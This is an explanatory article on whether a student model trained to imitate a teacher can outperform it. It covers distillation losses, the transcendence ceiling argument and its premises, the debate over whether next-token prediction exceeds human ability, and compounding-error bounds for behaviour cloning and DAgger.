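# Performance limits of imitating a teacher's outputs compared with learning the underlying rule

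## Teachers, students and measures of success

A machine-learning model can acquire a skill by copying a competent source, which may be a person, a program or another model. Engineers collect the source's outputs and adjust the new model until its own outputs match. They use this method to compress large language models into cheaper ones and to train robots from human demonstrations. Copying is convenient because the source can already do the task, but training measures only agreement with the source, so the model can also learn its mistakes. Evidence is mixed on the intuitive view that a model can outperform its source only by learning the rule behind the right outputs.

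### An adder that errs one time in ten

Suppose a teacher adds two whole numbers from 0 to 112 modulo 113, which means it keeps the remainder after dividing their sum by 113. For example, 100 + 50 gives 37. There are 12,769 possible questions, and the teacher gets 10% of its answers wrong. A student trains on many of the teacher's questions and answers, without being told which answers are wrong. The problem is to predict how the student will answer a new question.

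The student might reproduce the teacher's habits, including its errors, and score 90%. It might fit the teacher's answers badly and score less. Or it might learn to compute the sum itself, and then it would be right even where the teacher is wrong. Much depends on the kind of error. If the teacher slips at random, with a different wrong answer each time, the right answer remains the most common one for every question, and a student that always gave the most common answer would never err. If the teacher instead has a fixed list of about 1,277 questions that it always gets wrong in the same way, asking it again would not reveal the errors.

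The *teacher* is the person, program or model whose outputs the student copies, and the *student* is the model trained on those outputs. *Imitation* is training that credits the student only for matching the teacher. A *reward* is a number that scores how well an output does the task, regardless of what the teacher answered. Here it is 1 for the right sum and 0 for a wrong one. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (Santana, 2025) makes the same distinction for robots, where a human expert can either grade the machine's behaviour or demonstrate the task. The *underlying rule* is a procedure that gives the right output on every input, including inputs the student was never shown. Here the rule is "add, then take the remainder".

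### Forms of imitation

*Knowledge distillation* trains a student on a teacher model's output probabilities or generated outputs. Buciluă, Caruana and Niculescu-Mizil introduced an early version in 2006, called model compression. They ran unlabelled data through a large collection of models, recorded the scores, and trained one small network on them. *Do Deep Nets Really Need to be Deep?*, by Ba and Caruana, reports that the small networks had a thousandth of the parameters and were often just as accurate. In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) gave the technique its present name and a more general method based on "soft targets", the probabilities the teacher assigns to all possible answers.

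*Behavioural cloning* is supervised learning on recorded situations, with the teacher's action in each as the target. Its best-known forerunner is ALVINN, a small neural network that steered a converted Chevrolet van at Carnegie Mellon University in the late 1980s. The first version, which Pomerleau presented in *ALVINN*, learned from 1,200 computer-generated road pictures, each paired with the correct steering curve, and not from a human driver. Pomerleau's follow-up, *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, introduced the human teacher. The network took the camera image as input and the driver's current steering direction as the desired output, and about five minutes of driving at 4 miles per hour was enough to train it.

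*Black-box imitation* uses only the teacher's outputs, without its probabilities or weights. Kim and Rush introduced the basic method for language in 2016. Song and Zheng (2026) explain in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* that the student trains on whole responses written by the teacher. Many researchers would also call such a student distilled, so the categories overlap. The student of the faulty adder is a black-box imitator because it receives only the teacher's answer, 37 or 38, without the probability of either.

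### What the training minimises

Write p(j) for the probability that the teacher gives answer j to some question, and q(j) for the student's. When only the teacher's answer y is available, the usual loss is the cross-entropy on that answer, averaged over the training examples:

−log q(y)

The loss is zero if the student gives the teacher's answer with certainty, and it grows without limit as the student's probability for that answer approaches zero. Behavioural cloning with a finite set of actions uses the same formula, with the recorded action in place of y. When the teacher's full probabilities are available, the loss averages over them, and it splits into two parts:

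−Σ p(j) log q(j) = H(p) + KL(p ‖ q)

H(p) is the teacher's entropy, a measure of how widely its answers scatter. Nothing the student does can change it, so minimising cross-entropy amounts to minimising the other part, the *forward KL divergence*. Swapping the two distributions gives the *reverse KL divergence*:

Forward KL: KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(j) log [p(j) / q(j)]

Reverse KL: KL(q ‖ p) = Σ q(j) log [q(j) / p(j)]

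Forward and reverse KL divergence both measure how far the student's distribution is from the teacher's, and both are zero only when the two are identical. Forward KL weights each discrepancy by the teacher's probability, while reverse KL uses the student's.

Suppose the adder errs at random, giving the right sum with probability 0.9 and spreading the remaining 0.1 evenly over the 112 wrong ones. A student that always gives the right sum has infinite forward KL, because it assigns zero probability to answers that the teacher sometimes gives. Its reverse KL is log(1/0.9), or about 0.105 with natural logarithms. The student does the task perfectly, yet both losses would fall if it began to make the teacher's mistakes.

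### Two good answers and a bad one between them

Pomerleau reported that the 1988 network had trouble at forks in the road, where it might output two widely different steering directions, one for each branch. A teacher at such a fork might go left with probability 0.495, right with probability 0.495, and straight ahead into the verge with probability 0.01. A student able to reproduce those probabilities will do so whether it is trained with forward or reverse KL divergence. Zucchet and Linderman (2026) state more generally in *Divergence Controls Entropy in Distillation* that the two losses share the same optimum, and that the choice between them matters only when student and teacher differ substantially, for instance because the student cannot represent the teacher.

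So suppose the student is too crude to form two separate peaks. It can either spread its probability evenly or commit to one branch.

| Student | Left | Straight | Right | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0.36 | 0.91 |
| Committed | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1.59 | 0.63 |

Forward KL is lower for the spread student. The committed student almost never turns right, which the teacher does half the time, and this adds 0.495 × log(0.495/0.01), about 1.93, to its loss. Reverse KL is lower for the committed student, because the spread one goes straight a third of the time, which the teacher hardly ever does, and this adds about 1.17. Researchers call forward KL *mode-covering* and reverse KL *mode-seeking*, a mode being a peak of the distribution. *Explain in Your Own Words* (2026) gives the same account for a two-peaked teacher and a one-peaked student.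 For the van, the committed student is clearly better, even though it leaves out half of what the teacher does.

Zucchet and Linderman proved that when a network with the usual softmax output layer is trained with forward KL to a local optimum, the student's average entropy equals the teacher's plus any remaining divergence. A student that cannot match its teacher therefore ends up more uncertain than the teacher. Reverse KL does not guarantee this. In their small simulated language model, it usually lowered entropy, but raised it when the student had too many contexts to fit or when the teacher's answers were very diffuse.

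Evidence is mixed on whether forward or reverse KL works better in practice. *Diversity-Aware Reverse Kullback-Leibler Divergence for Large Language Model Distillation* (2026) reports that recent language-model work has moved towards reverse KL because it gave better results. Busbridge and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, found the opposite when they distilled a model of 1.82 billion parameters into one of 546 million. Forward KL reached a cross-entropy of 2.42 on the data, better than the 2.70 for reverse KL. But cross-entropy on data is also a forward measure, which penalises a model for leaving anything out, so this test favours forward KL. Ramesh, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025), in *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation*, scored answers instead. They found reverse KL the most consistent of three methods, but found no significant difference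 between the methods on average in mathematics or commonsense reasoning.

### Whose sequences the student trains on

A single sum is one output, but text and driving are sequences in which each step depends on the steps before. Suppose the adder totals a list of ten numbers modulo 113 and writes down the running total after each one. *Off-policy* training uses sequences produced by the teacher, so the student practises continuing from the teacher's totals. In *on-policy* training, the student writes out its own working and the teacher then scores it. If the student gets the fourth total wrong, the teacher scores the fifth step from that wrong total, a situation that might never have occurred in the teacher's own working. Song and Zheng use "on-policy" strictly, so they count sequences from an earlier version of the student as off-policy for the current one.

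The source of the sequences and the choice of divergence are separate decisions, although researchers often change both at once. Zucchet and Linderman varied them independently in language models. On-policy distillation has a reputation for producing students with less varied output, and they traced this effect to the reverse KL that usually accompanies it rather than to sampling from the student.

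### Fidelity and task performance

There are two ways to grade a student. *Fidelity* is how often, or how closely, its outputs match the teacher's, whether or not the teacher is right. *Task performance* is how well its outputs meet the task's own standard. Each question falls into one of four cells, depending on whether the student matches the teacher and whether the student is right.

| | Student agrees with the teacher | Student disagrees |
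|---|---|---|
| **Teacher right** | A: a right answer copied | B: a right answer lost |
| **Teacher wrong** | C: an error copied | D: an error avoided, though the student may be wrong in its own way |

Fidelity is the share of questions in A and C. The teacher's task performance is A plus B, and the student's is A plus the part of D where its answer is right. Both totals include A, so the student outperforms the teacher exactly when the teacher's errors it corrects outnumber the questions it gets wrong that the teacher got right.

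A perfect copy of the adder that has a fixed list of errors has 100% fidelity and 90% task performance. Learning the rule instead raises a student's task performance to 100% but lowers its fidelity to 90%.

Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021), in *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, found a trade-off between matching the teacher and accuracy in image classifiers. They distilled a network into a second one of identical design, using CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, and then added synthetic images to the training set. As they added images, the student agreed more with its teacher but became less accurate on test photographs. The student had initially been more accurate than its teacher, which was possible only because it did not fully match the teacher's outputs. When the teacher was a group of three networks whose predictions were combined, agreement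 and accuracy rose together, though accuracy rose only slightly. Matching the teacher closely is more useful when the teacher has learned a good deal that the student would not learn alone.

High agreement is also weak evidence of copying. Any program that adds correctly will agree with the faulty adder on 90% of questions without having seen any of its answers. Stanton and colleagues controlled for this by distilling other students from unrelated teachers, and these students often agreed with the original teacher nearly as much as its own student did.

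In language models, the two measures seem even less closely linked. Ramesh and colleagues distilled students of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters and compared the students' agreement with their teachers to their performance on six sets of mathematics problems. The rank correlation was negative on all six, from −0.09 to −0.63, but on most it was not distinguishable from zero. Student size probably explains some of this, since larger students agreed less with their teachers after distillation. The results do not show that making a given student more faithful to its teacher would make it perform worse.

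### Why a student stops where it does

Several limits can make a student's score level off at or below its teacher's, and they are easy to confuse because they can all produce the same score.

One limit is the optimum of the training objective, which is what the student would do if training succeeded completely. Ba and Caruana note that a perfect mimic makes the same predictions and mistakes as the model it copies. For the adder with fixed errors, that means 90% accuracy, which neither a larger student nor longer training would raise. The formal argument that a copy cannot beat its teacher rests on this limit.

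With imperfect fitting, by contrast, the optimum exists but training does not reach it. Stanton and colleagues isolated this problem by giving the student and teacher the same architecture, so that the teacher's weights were a known perfect solution. The student agreed with the teacher on 79% of the training images after 300 passes through the data, and on 83% after 5,000. Agreement jumped to nearly 100% only when they started the student more than a third of the way from random weights to the teacher's. Missing data can also cause a shortfall, since a student may match the teacher on every training example and still differ on other inputs.

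A student's size can also limit its performance. A student that stores the adder's answers one by one needs room for 12,769 of them. If it has room for only 5,000, it must get most of the rest wrong unless it finds something more compact than a list. But errors that seem due to size can have another cause. In Ba and Caruana's speech-recognition experiments, a network with a single large hidden layer and about 12 million parameters misidentified 23.1% of speech sounds after training on the original labels. A single-hidden-layer network with about as many parameters, trained to mimic a group of nine deeper networks, misidentified 21.6%, so the first network's size had not prevented a better result. Enlarging the mimic to 180 million parameters cut the error to 20.0%, compared with the teacher's 18.5%. Ba and Caruana attributed the remaining gap to a shortage of unlabelled speech for the teacher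 to label.

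## The argument that a copy cannot beat its teacher

A perfect copy makes the same mistakes as its teacher, so it seems that copying can never produce a student better than its teacher. People often say this about language models: they learn from human writing, so they can become no smarter than the humans who wrote it. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, proved a version of this claim that holds for any number of teachers. Written out in full, the argument has five premises:

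1. The student reproduces the teachers' output distribution exactly.
2. It samples from that distribution unchanged.
3. Which teacher answers a question does not depend on who is good at it.
4. Nothing but the teachers' outputs shapes what the student learns.
5. The student's test uses inputs like those in its training.

Conclusion: the student's expected reward is at most that of the best teacher.

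### Why the copy scores the teachers' average

Zhang and colleagues consider k teachers, whom they call experts. Teacher i is a function that takes an input x, such as a question or a chess position, and gives a probability f_i(y | x) to each possible output y. For every training example, a teacher picked uniformly at random answers a randomly drawn input. The student sees the answer but not who gave it, so its data come from the average of the teachers' distributions:

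f̄(y | x) = (1/k) Σ f_i(y | x)

The student minimises cross-entropy on unlimited data and can represent any function, so the trained student, f̂, equals this average, f̄.

Now let r(x, y) be the reward for output y on input x. The expected reward of any student or teacher f, averaged over the test inputs, is

R(f) = E_x [ Σ_y f(y | x) r(x, y) ]

In their Definition 1, Zhang and colleagues use the word "transcendence" for the case where R(f̂) is greater than the largest R(f_i), meaning that the student outscores even the best teacher. Their Proposition 1 rules this out. In the formula for R, the probabilities f(y | x) are only weights on the rewards, so averaging the teachers' distributions also averages their rewards:

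R(f̂) = (1/k) Σ R(f_i) ≤ max R(f_i)

Suppose a student copies two teachers equally often, one right 90% of the time and the other 50%. The student is then right 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 70% of the time, 20 points below the better teacher. It matches its best teacher only if all its teachers are equally good or if it has just one.

### How much depends on each premise

Premise 2 matters because averaging probabilities is different from averaging answers. Suppose a bridge is 100 metres long, and two people estimate it at 90 and 110 metres. A student that samples from their answers will say 90 or 110, and will be 10 metres off every time. Reporting the mean would give the correct length, but the student would no longer be sampling from what it learned, as premise 2 requires. Sampling at low temperature, which favours the most probable answer, also departs from this premise.

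Zhang and colleagues assume more than premise 3 requires. If the 90% teacher supplied any fixed share w of the answers to every question, the copy would score 0.5 + 0.4w, which is at most 0.9. The copy can score higher only if the shares vary from question to question. Zhang and colleagues mention this possibility but leave it to later work, and Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) took it up in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*.

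For example, suppose a lawyer is right on 90% of legal questions and 50% of questions about cryptography, and a cryptographer is the reverse. On an even mix of questions each scores 70%, and so does their copy if each of them answers half of everything. But if each writes 80% of the answers in their own field, the copy is right 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 82% of the time, and beats both. For two teachers a and b, Abreu and colleagues prove that the student can outscore both only if

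E_x [ (r_a(x) − r_b(x)) (g_a(x) − g_b(x)) ] > 0

Here r_a(x) is teacher a's expected reward on question x, and g_a(x) is the probability that an answer to x comes from teacher a. For the copy to beat the better teacher, roughly, whoever is better at a question must also be more likely to answer it, but this is not sufficient. The copy's reward equals the teachers' average plus half of the quantity above, so it beats the better teacher only when that quantity is larger than the gap between the two teachers' scores. In the example the gap is zero and the quantity is 0.24, so the copy scores 12 points higher than either teacher.

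Premise 4 makes premise 1 believable but is not used in the arithmetic. There is little reason to expect a student to settle on the teachers' average if it has prior knowledge or if a verifier also scores its outputs during training. Even without these, premise 1 is hard to meet, because no real student has unlimited data or can represent every function. When premise 1 fails, a poor fit usually lowers the score, while learning the rule, as with the faulty adder, raises it.

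On premise 5, matching the teachers on the training inputs doesn't guarantee matching them on other inputs. Zhang and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that every possible input has some chance of appearing in training. They acknowledge that this assumption is unrealistic even for chess, where most positions after about move 15 are new, and that a theory of composition or reasoning would have to drop it.

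### What the ceiling does not limit

The conclusion is about the expected reward of a single answer, compared with that of the best single teacher. Speed and cost count only if the reward includes them. Buciluă, Caruana and Niculescu-Mizil trained small networks that were often as accurate as the far larger collections of models they copied. By this measure, the small networks would be no better than their teachers, although they are much cheaper to run.

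The argument also applies only partly to breadth. A copy that matched the best lawyer on law and the best cryptographer on cryptography would be more capable overall than either, even if it never beat a specialist at their own subject. Cunningham (2023), in *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans*, separates four meanings of "superhuman". In the weakest sense, the AI makes smaller errors than people do on average. In two others, it beats the crowd's averaged answer or the best individual person. In the strongest sense, it beats whoever is best at each question. Zhang and colleagues' definition corresponds to beating the best individual. Cunningham argues that imitation can easily achieve all but the strongest sense, by removing noise and combining specialists.

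The ceiling also does not apply to the best of many samples. Suppose two teachers each know the answers to a different half of a quiz and always give the same wrong answers to the other half. Each scores 50%. A copy trained equally on both has an even chance of being right on every question, so it also scores 50% on average with one attempt. But if it makes five independent attempts at each question, at least one will be right about 97% of the time, while either teacher would still score 50% after any number of attempts. The gain is useful only if something, such as a verifier, can pick out the right answer.

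### Is predicting a text harder than writing it?

Many people who believe in a ceiling argue instead that copying someone should not require any ability that the person lacks. *Is GPT-N bounded by human capabilities?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes this view but rejects it. On this view, a future language model could predict human text by modelling the humans who wrote it. Training would give the model no reason to learn the genome of the next pandemic virus, for example, because nobody knows that genome, so it appears in no text.

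The post responds that humans are not the only source of the text. If the internet contains many games played by the chess program Stockfish, a model needs superhuman chess ability to predict them well, even though a human typed them in. This is a good reply to the claim about humans, but it does not weaken the formal argument, because Stockfish chose the moves and is therefore the teacher.

In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (GPTs are OpenAI's series of language models), the AI-risk writer Yudkowsky (2023) makes the stronger claim that predicting text can take more ability than writing it, even when a person composed the text. For example, a web page might list products of two primes, each followed by its factors, such as "8633, 89, 97". The writer can easily pick two primes and multiply them, but a model that reads from left to right sees the product first and must factor it to predict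 what comes next. No known method does this efficiently on an ordinary computer when the primes are large.

Yudkowsky's other examples are less mathematical. A scientist writes up the results of an experiment after seeing them, while a model must predict them from the description of the method. People make mistakes without trying, but predicting which mistake someone will make takes a good understanding of that person. A writer may spend hours on a passage that the model must predict with a small, fixed amount of computation per word. *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated*, a newsletter post from July 2026, adds an example that it credits to Yudkowsky and Soares. Doctors who do not understand a new disease can still record that a patient with a cough later developed a fever. To predict "fever" reliably, a model would need something like a theory of the disease.

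Computer scientists have made the factoring example precise. Cao and Vempala (2025), in *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction*, point out that a program can quickly generate sentences that state a number's prime factors by choosing the primes first. A language model that has to complete such a sentence will fail once the numbers are large enough, assuming that factoring is as hard as most experts believe. Arnon, Bogdanov and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations on Autoregressive Token Generation via Sequential Sampling*, credit the basic observation to Wu and extend it to every one-way function (one that is easy to compute but hard to reverse). A generator that works from left to right and keeps no hidden memory between steps cannot efficiently produce the function's output followed by the input that gave it. A generator that can insert text anywhere can do so by writing the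 input first and then putting the output in front. Better training would not help the left-to-right generator, since the limit applies even to one designed with full knowledge of the target distribution.

So copying can require abilities that the writer does not have. This is consistent with Proposition 1, because its proof assumes that teacher and student receive the same input. The writer of the list had extra information, since they knew the primes before they wrote down the product. The ceiling is therefore set by the text, which is always right, and not by the writer's ability to factor a product they are given. A perfect student would do no better than the list, but it could factor a new number of the same kind supplied by a stranger, which the writer could not do. The doctors also have extra information, because they saw the patient and know about the fever.

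The same examples also give a reason to expect copies to do worse than their teachers. A real model that cannot factor large numbers will continue the writer's error-free list with plausible but wrong factors. Premise 1 then fails, and the student performs below the ceiling.

In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) draw a related distinction between how well a model predicts its data and how much structure it learns from them. They argue that a model with limited computing power can learn more structure than the process that generated the data contains, even though no model can predict the data better, on average, than that process. Their example is Conway's Game of Life, in which a few simple rules switch the cells of a grid on and off. An observer with unlimited computing power could apply the rules step by step. A weaker one does better to learn which moving shapes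 emerge and how they behave, neither of which is stated in the rules. This extra knowledge makes up for a lack of computing power, but it does not let the weaker observer predict better than the rules do.

### Objections to Yudkowsky's argument

Much of the debate was about Yudkowsky's statement that GPTs' training task is "harder than being an actual human". One commenter called the comparison a type error, because predicting text is a task, whereas being human is closer to a level of performance. Human brains also make predictions, and predicting perfectly what the eye will see next would be as hard as predicting the internet perfectly. Yudkowsky agreed that comparing the two tasks in the abstract would be false. He said he was answering a narrower argument, that AIs cannot learn abilities humans lack because imitating humans would never require them.

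The dispute continued in later reviews of *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*. One reviewer still considered the reasoning invalid but the conclusion correct. Another commenter read the phrase as meaning that the task is harder than performing it as well as a human does, and Yudkowsky confirmed that he meant this. The commenter added that the same is true of practically all tasks, including chess and calculating digits of pi. On this reading, the claim is correct but modest. Training continues to reward improvement beyond the human level, but this does not show that any particular model will exceed that level.

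Several readers doubted that models would become such good predictors. One saw no reason to think that models of realistic size, trained on a realistic amount of text, could do so. Another suspected that training would mostly improve performance on the many easier sequences, and that models would memorise the hardest ones instead of working them out. These objections concern what students achieve in practice, so examples about ideal predictors cannot settle them.

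A different objection, which a commenter attributed to the AI researcher Yann LeCun, is that good prediction of the next word does not guarantee good writing. A model generating text has to continue from its own words, so an early mistake can lead it further and further from anything it saw in training. Someone replied that a sufficiently reliable model should be able to recover. Cao and Vempala partly address the objection in their main theorem. They prove that training a recurrent network (one that carries a memory from step to step) on next-word prediction can make its next k words nearly indistinguishable from real text to any checking program of limited size. The network must be larger for larger k, but not for longer documents. However, the guarantee assumes that the k words follow a genuine passage, so it does not cover a model that has been continuing its own text for much more than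 k words.

Another reviewer objected that the post's title is about what GPTs are, while its examples only concern the task they train on. Alexander (2026) makes a similar distinction in *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, arguing that AIs are next-word predictors only in the sense that humans are next-sensation predictors, and that in other senses neither description is true.

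### What a copy of many people might contain

A model whose outputs never exceed human level might still have learned something more capable than those outputs suggest. *What kinds of algorithms do multi-human imitators learn*, a post written with Joar Skalse, lists five guesses about what a model learns from the writing of many people. The post is openly speculative and based on less than an hour of thought about the subject.

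In the most limited case, the AI would have separate models of individual people or groups and select whichever fits the prompt. Further training could then do little more than produce a slightly different person. The AI might instead represent a space of possible people, but with each person's knowledge and abilities so closely linked that it would still be hard to build anyone superhuman.

The other three guesses leave more room for improvement. One, from an earlier post, is that the simplest way to represent so many writers is a single superhuman reasoner plus a memorised list of each group's biases and gaps in knowledge. Another is that the AI has a superhuman model of the world and uses it to work out what a given writer would know and say. Further training could then make it imagine a writer who knows everything. The last is that the AI is like an extremely capable psychologist who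 thinks with human methods and plays less able characters.

In the discussion of the earlier post, one commenter argued that some version of the idea must be true, because a large model has memorised more of Wikipedia and learned more programming languages than any one person. The commenter thought it would be remarkable if no prompt or further training could ever bring that knowledge together. The reply was that this would not be so surprising, because some knowledge might be accessible only when the prompt resembles a particular kind of writer's work.

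All five kinds of model could produce the same text, so the ceiling could apply equally to all of them. Their differences would show only after further training of another kind, such as reinforcement learning, which drops premise 4. One reviewer of Yudkowsky's post made the related point that by 2024 the question of what a model trained only to predict human text could do was already academic, because developers were adding synthetic data and training on human ratings.

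### Which premise each method gives up

Abreu and colleagues describe three ways for a student to outperform its teachers: removing their random errors, relying on whichever teacher knows the subject, and generalising to questions that none of them could answer. Cunningham has similar categories and adds better prior assumptions and the use of tacit knowledge, which people apply in their judgements but cannot put into words. The table matches these and other known methods to the premises.

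| How the student beats the teacher | Premise it gives up |
|---|---|
| It learns the underlying rule and does not reproduce the teacher's errors | 1 |
| It gives the most probable answer, or an average, instead of a random sample | 2 |
| A verifier picks the best of its samples | 2 |
| It learns from teachers who mostly answer questions they are good at | 3 |
| It has prior knowledge or better assumptions than the teacher | 4 |
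| Its training includes a verifier's scores or human ratings | 4 |
| It combines what several teachers know to answer new kinds of question | 5 |

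## Why copies often fall below the teacher

Real students rarely make the exact copy that premise 1 of the ceiling argument requires, and their performance can fall much further below the teacher's than their error rate suggests. In a task with many steps, one mistake can lead the student into situations the teacher never demonstrated. If the teacher acts on information the student cannot see, even unlimited data will not produce an exact copy.

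### How small errors add up

When a model learns to drive by copying a teacher, its own steering determines what its camera records next, so one error can lead to others. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the model's total error can therefore grow with the square of the task's length.

The bound is easy to derive for a deterministic teacher. Suppose the task has T steps, each costing between 0 and 1, and the student's action differs from the teacher's on an average fraction ε of the steps in the teacher's own runs. Until its first mistake, the student has done exactly what the teacher would have done, so it has met only the situations that the teacher meets. The chance of a first mistake at step t is therefore at most ε_t, the student's error rate at that step of the teacher's runs. After that, ε gives no information about how the student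 will behave, and in the worst case it pays a cost of 1 on every remaining step. There are at most T of these. The error rates ε_t sum to Tε, so adding up over every step where the first mistake could occur gives

extra cost ≤ Σ ε_t × T = T²ε

Suppose a student errs on 1% of steps in a 100-step task and can never recover. About 37% of its runs (0.99^100) contain no errors. If the first mistaken step and all later ones count as lost, the student loses about 37 steps per run on average, while a student that recovered immediately would lose one. Over 200 steps, only 13% of runs contain no errors, and the average loss triples to 114 steps. The bound T²ε is loose here, since it equals 100 for the shorter task, which is every step. The quadratic growth is clearer when errors are rare. At an error rate of one in 10,000 steps, doubling the length from 100 to 200 raises the average loss from about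 0.5 steps to about 2.

No proof could remove the square without further assumptions. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, cite examples in which the loss grows quadratically. In one, by Kääriäinen, a model predicts each item of a sequence from its own previous output. With a 1% error rate over 100 steps, the paper's formula gives about 29 mistakes on average. Critics of next-word prediction raised the same worry about language models.

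### DAgger: practising on the student's own mistakes

Ross and Bagnell's remedy was to let the student influence where the teacher gives its demonstrations. Ross and colleagues turned this into a simpler algorithm called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation:

1. Record the teacher doing the task, and train a student on the recordings.
2. Let the student do the task, and record the situations it reaches.
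3. Ask the teacher what it would have done in each of those situations.
4. Add the answers to the data, train a new student on everything, and return to step 2.

At the end, the engineer keeps the student that does best on a validation test. In a common variant, the teacher takes some of the actions in early rounds, so that a poor first student does not fill the data with situations a better one would never reach.

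To see why this can help, imagine a run in which the student takes the first t actions and the teacher finishes the task. If t is 0, this is the teacher's own run, and if t is T, it is the student's. Raising t by one changes a single action, in a situation that the student reached by itself. If the two disagree there, the cost rises by at most u, the most that one wrong action can add when the teacher takes over immediately afterwards. There are T such changes, so if ε now stands for the student's average error rate in *its own* runs,

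extra cost ≤ uTε

If the teacher can repair any mistake within five steps, a student with a 1% error rate loses at most about five steps in 100. But if mistakes are irreversible, u can be as large as T, and the bound is quadratic in T again. In the earlier example, where the student could never recover, DAgger could help only by making the student's errors rarer.

The two bounds also use different error rates. A student may find it harder to match the teacher in the unusual situations it reaches than on the teacher's own runs. Ross and colleagues proved that after roughly uT rounds, ignoring logarithmic factors, at least one of the students performs worse than the teacher by at most uTε plus a constant. Here ε is the error of the best single policy (a rule for choosing actions) on all the situations collected. Their proof assumes a strongly convex loss and unlimited runs in each round.

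In the DAgger experiments, the gain was large where mistakes changed what the student saw next. In the racing game Super Tux Kart, one student steered a kart on a track floating in space. Training on more laps by a human driver did not improve the clone, because the laps were similar and rarely showed how to recover. After 15 rounds of DAgger, the student never fell off the track. In Super Mario Bros., the teacher always jumped over obstacles from a distance, so the clone often got stuck right up against one. DAgger's best student travelled an average of 3,030 units per stage, out of about 4,200 to 4,300. In handwriting recognition, where an error could affect later predictions only through the previously predicted letter, DAgger raised accuracy from 83.6% to just 85.5%.

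The drawback is that the teacher has to answer all the questions. A program can do this easily, but a human driver who isn't at the wheel may find it hard to say how they would steer from the verge.

### When long tasks are no harder to clone

For more than a decade, the quadratic bound was the standard theoretical reason to prefer methods like DAgger. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that cloning can do much better than this if the student is able to represent the teacher. They analysed cloning with log loss, another name for cross-entropy on the teacher's actions. Suppose the student learns from n complete demonstrations by a deterministic teacher, who is one of |Π| policies that the student can represent, and no run can earn a total reward above R. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

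teacher's expected reward − student's expected reward ≤ 8R log(2|Π|/δ) / n

The bound does not depend on the length of the task because the proof works with whole runs instead of single steps. A run counts as failed if student and teacher would disagree anywhere in it, and each failed run loses at most R in reward. The share of failed runs is the same whether the teacher or the student is acting, because their runs are identical up to the first disagreement. The teacher's demonstrations are therefore enough to estimate this share. Minimising log loss amounts to estimating the probabilities of whole runs, and the estimation error shrinks as the number of demonstrations n grows, however long each run is.

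The student from the earlier example, with a 1% chance of error at each of 100 steps, fails on 63% of runs, so the chance that its policy would agree with the teacher throughout ten demonstrations is 0.37^10, or about 4 in 100,000. A student that could represent the teacher would normally find a policy that fits the demonstrations better. If the 1% error rate persists, it probably has another cause, such as a student that cannot represent the teacher, incomplete training, or too few demonstrations to rule out all the wrong policies.

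This does not contradict Ross and Bagnell, who start from a given error rate, however training produced it. The older analysis of cloning combined two worst cases that do not occur together. For a given share of failed runs, the error rate per step is highest when the student errs throughout each failed run, but the damage per error is greatest when each failed run contains only one error, which ruins the run.

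"No dependence on length" also has conditions. If every step can earn a reward, R itself grows with T. And if the student must learn a separate rule for each step, the logarithm of |Π| grows with T too. The number of demonstrations needed then grows as follows:

| | One rule shared by all steps | A separate rule for each step |
|---|---|---|
| Total reward has a fixed limit | Does not grow with T | Grows with T |
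| Every step can earn a reward | Grows with T | Grows with T² |

Most modern students share one network across all steps, so the left-hand column usually applies. Learning is slower when the teacher acts at random, with the shortfall shrinking in proportion to 1/√n. In that case, if every step earns a reward, the number of demonstrations needed can grow with T², even with a shared rule.

Foster and colleagues also proved that no method that queries the teacher, including DAgger, can improve on these rates for every set of policies. Querying the teacher can still help in particular cases, such as a two-step task they constructed. The teacher's first action follows a very complicated random pattern, but its second can make up for any first action by a simple rule. A clone has to learn the whole pattern, while DAgger needs to learn only the correction.

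Foster and colleagues' experiments mostly fit the theory. They cloned a simulated walking figure and a player of the Atari game Beamrider on tasks of 50 to 500 steps, with total reward rescaled to stay constant. As the tasks got longer, the clone's shortfall stayed about the same, and in Beamrider it shrank slightly. The shortfall did grow in a language task of closing brackets in the right order, which they attribute to the more complex policy that longer sequences require. The conditions were favourable, though, because each student had the same architecture as its teacher and so could in principle match it exactly.

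### Learning from a teacher that slips

In practice, methods that query the teacher on the student's own outputs often beat cloning, even when the teacher and student have the same architecture. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (Sriraman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation, which is that the teacher may be a noisy version of the one the student should match. At each step, the noisy teacher takes the clean teacher's action with probability 1 − η and otherwise draws an action from a noise distribution. The faulty adder is such a teacher when it makes random errors while writing out running totals. The student learns only from the noisy teacher, but its score is compared with the clean teacher's.

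If noise corrupts each step with probability η, a demonstration of T steps stays clean with probability (1 − η)^T. In a long task, the data may therefore contain almost no examples of what to do late in a clean run. Sriraman and colleagues proved that the number of demonstrations a clone needs can grow in proportion to (1 − η)^−(T+2). For 100 steps, this factor is about 2.8 with 1% noise and about 46,000 with 10% noise. In the worst case, no method that learns from fixed demonstrations can avoid this exponential growth, even if the clean teacher is deterministic and the student knows exactly how the noise works.

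On-policy learning avoids the problem because the student's action, not the teacher's, determines the next situation. A mistake by the teacher then spoils one label but doesn't send the rest of the run off course. When the noise is known, the number of runs the NAIL algorithm needs grows no faster than T²/(1 − η)².

If the noise is unknown, the student may be unable to tell the clean teacher's actions from those caused by noise. Sriraman and colleagues therefore assume that the clean teacher is deterministic and that no single action receives more than a share ρ of the noise. They also assume that η(1 + ρ) stays below 1 by some margin, which guarantees that the clean teacher's action remains the noisy teacher's most probable one. Under these assumptions, the required number of runs does not depend on T.

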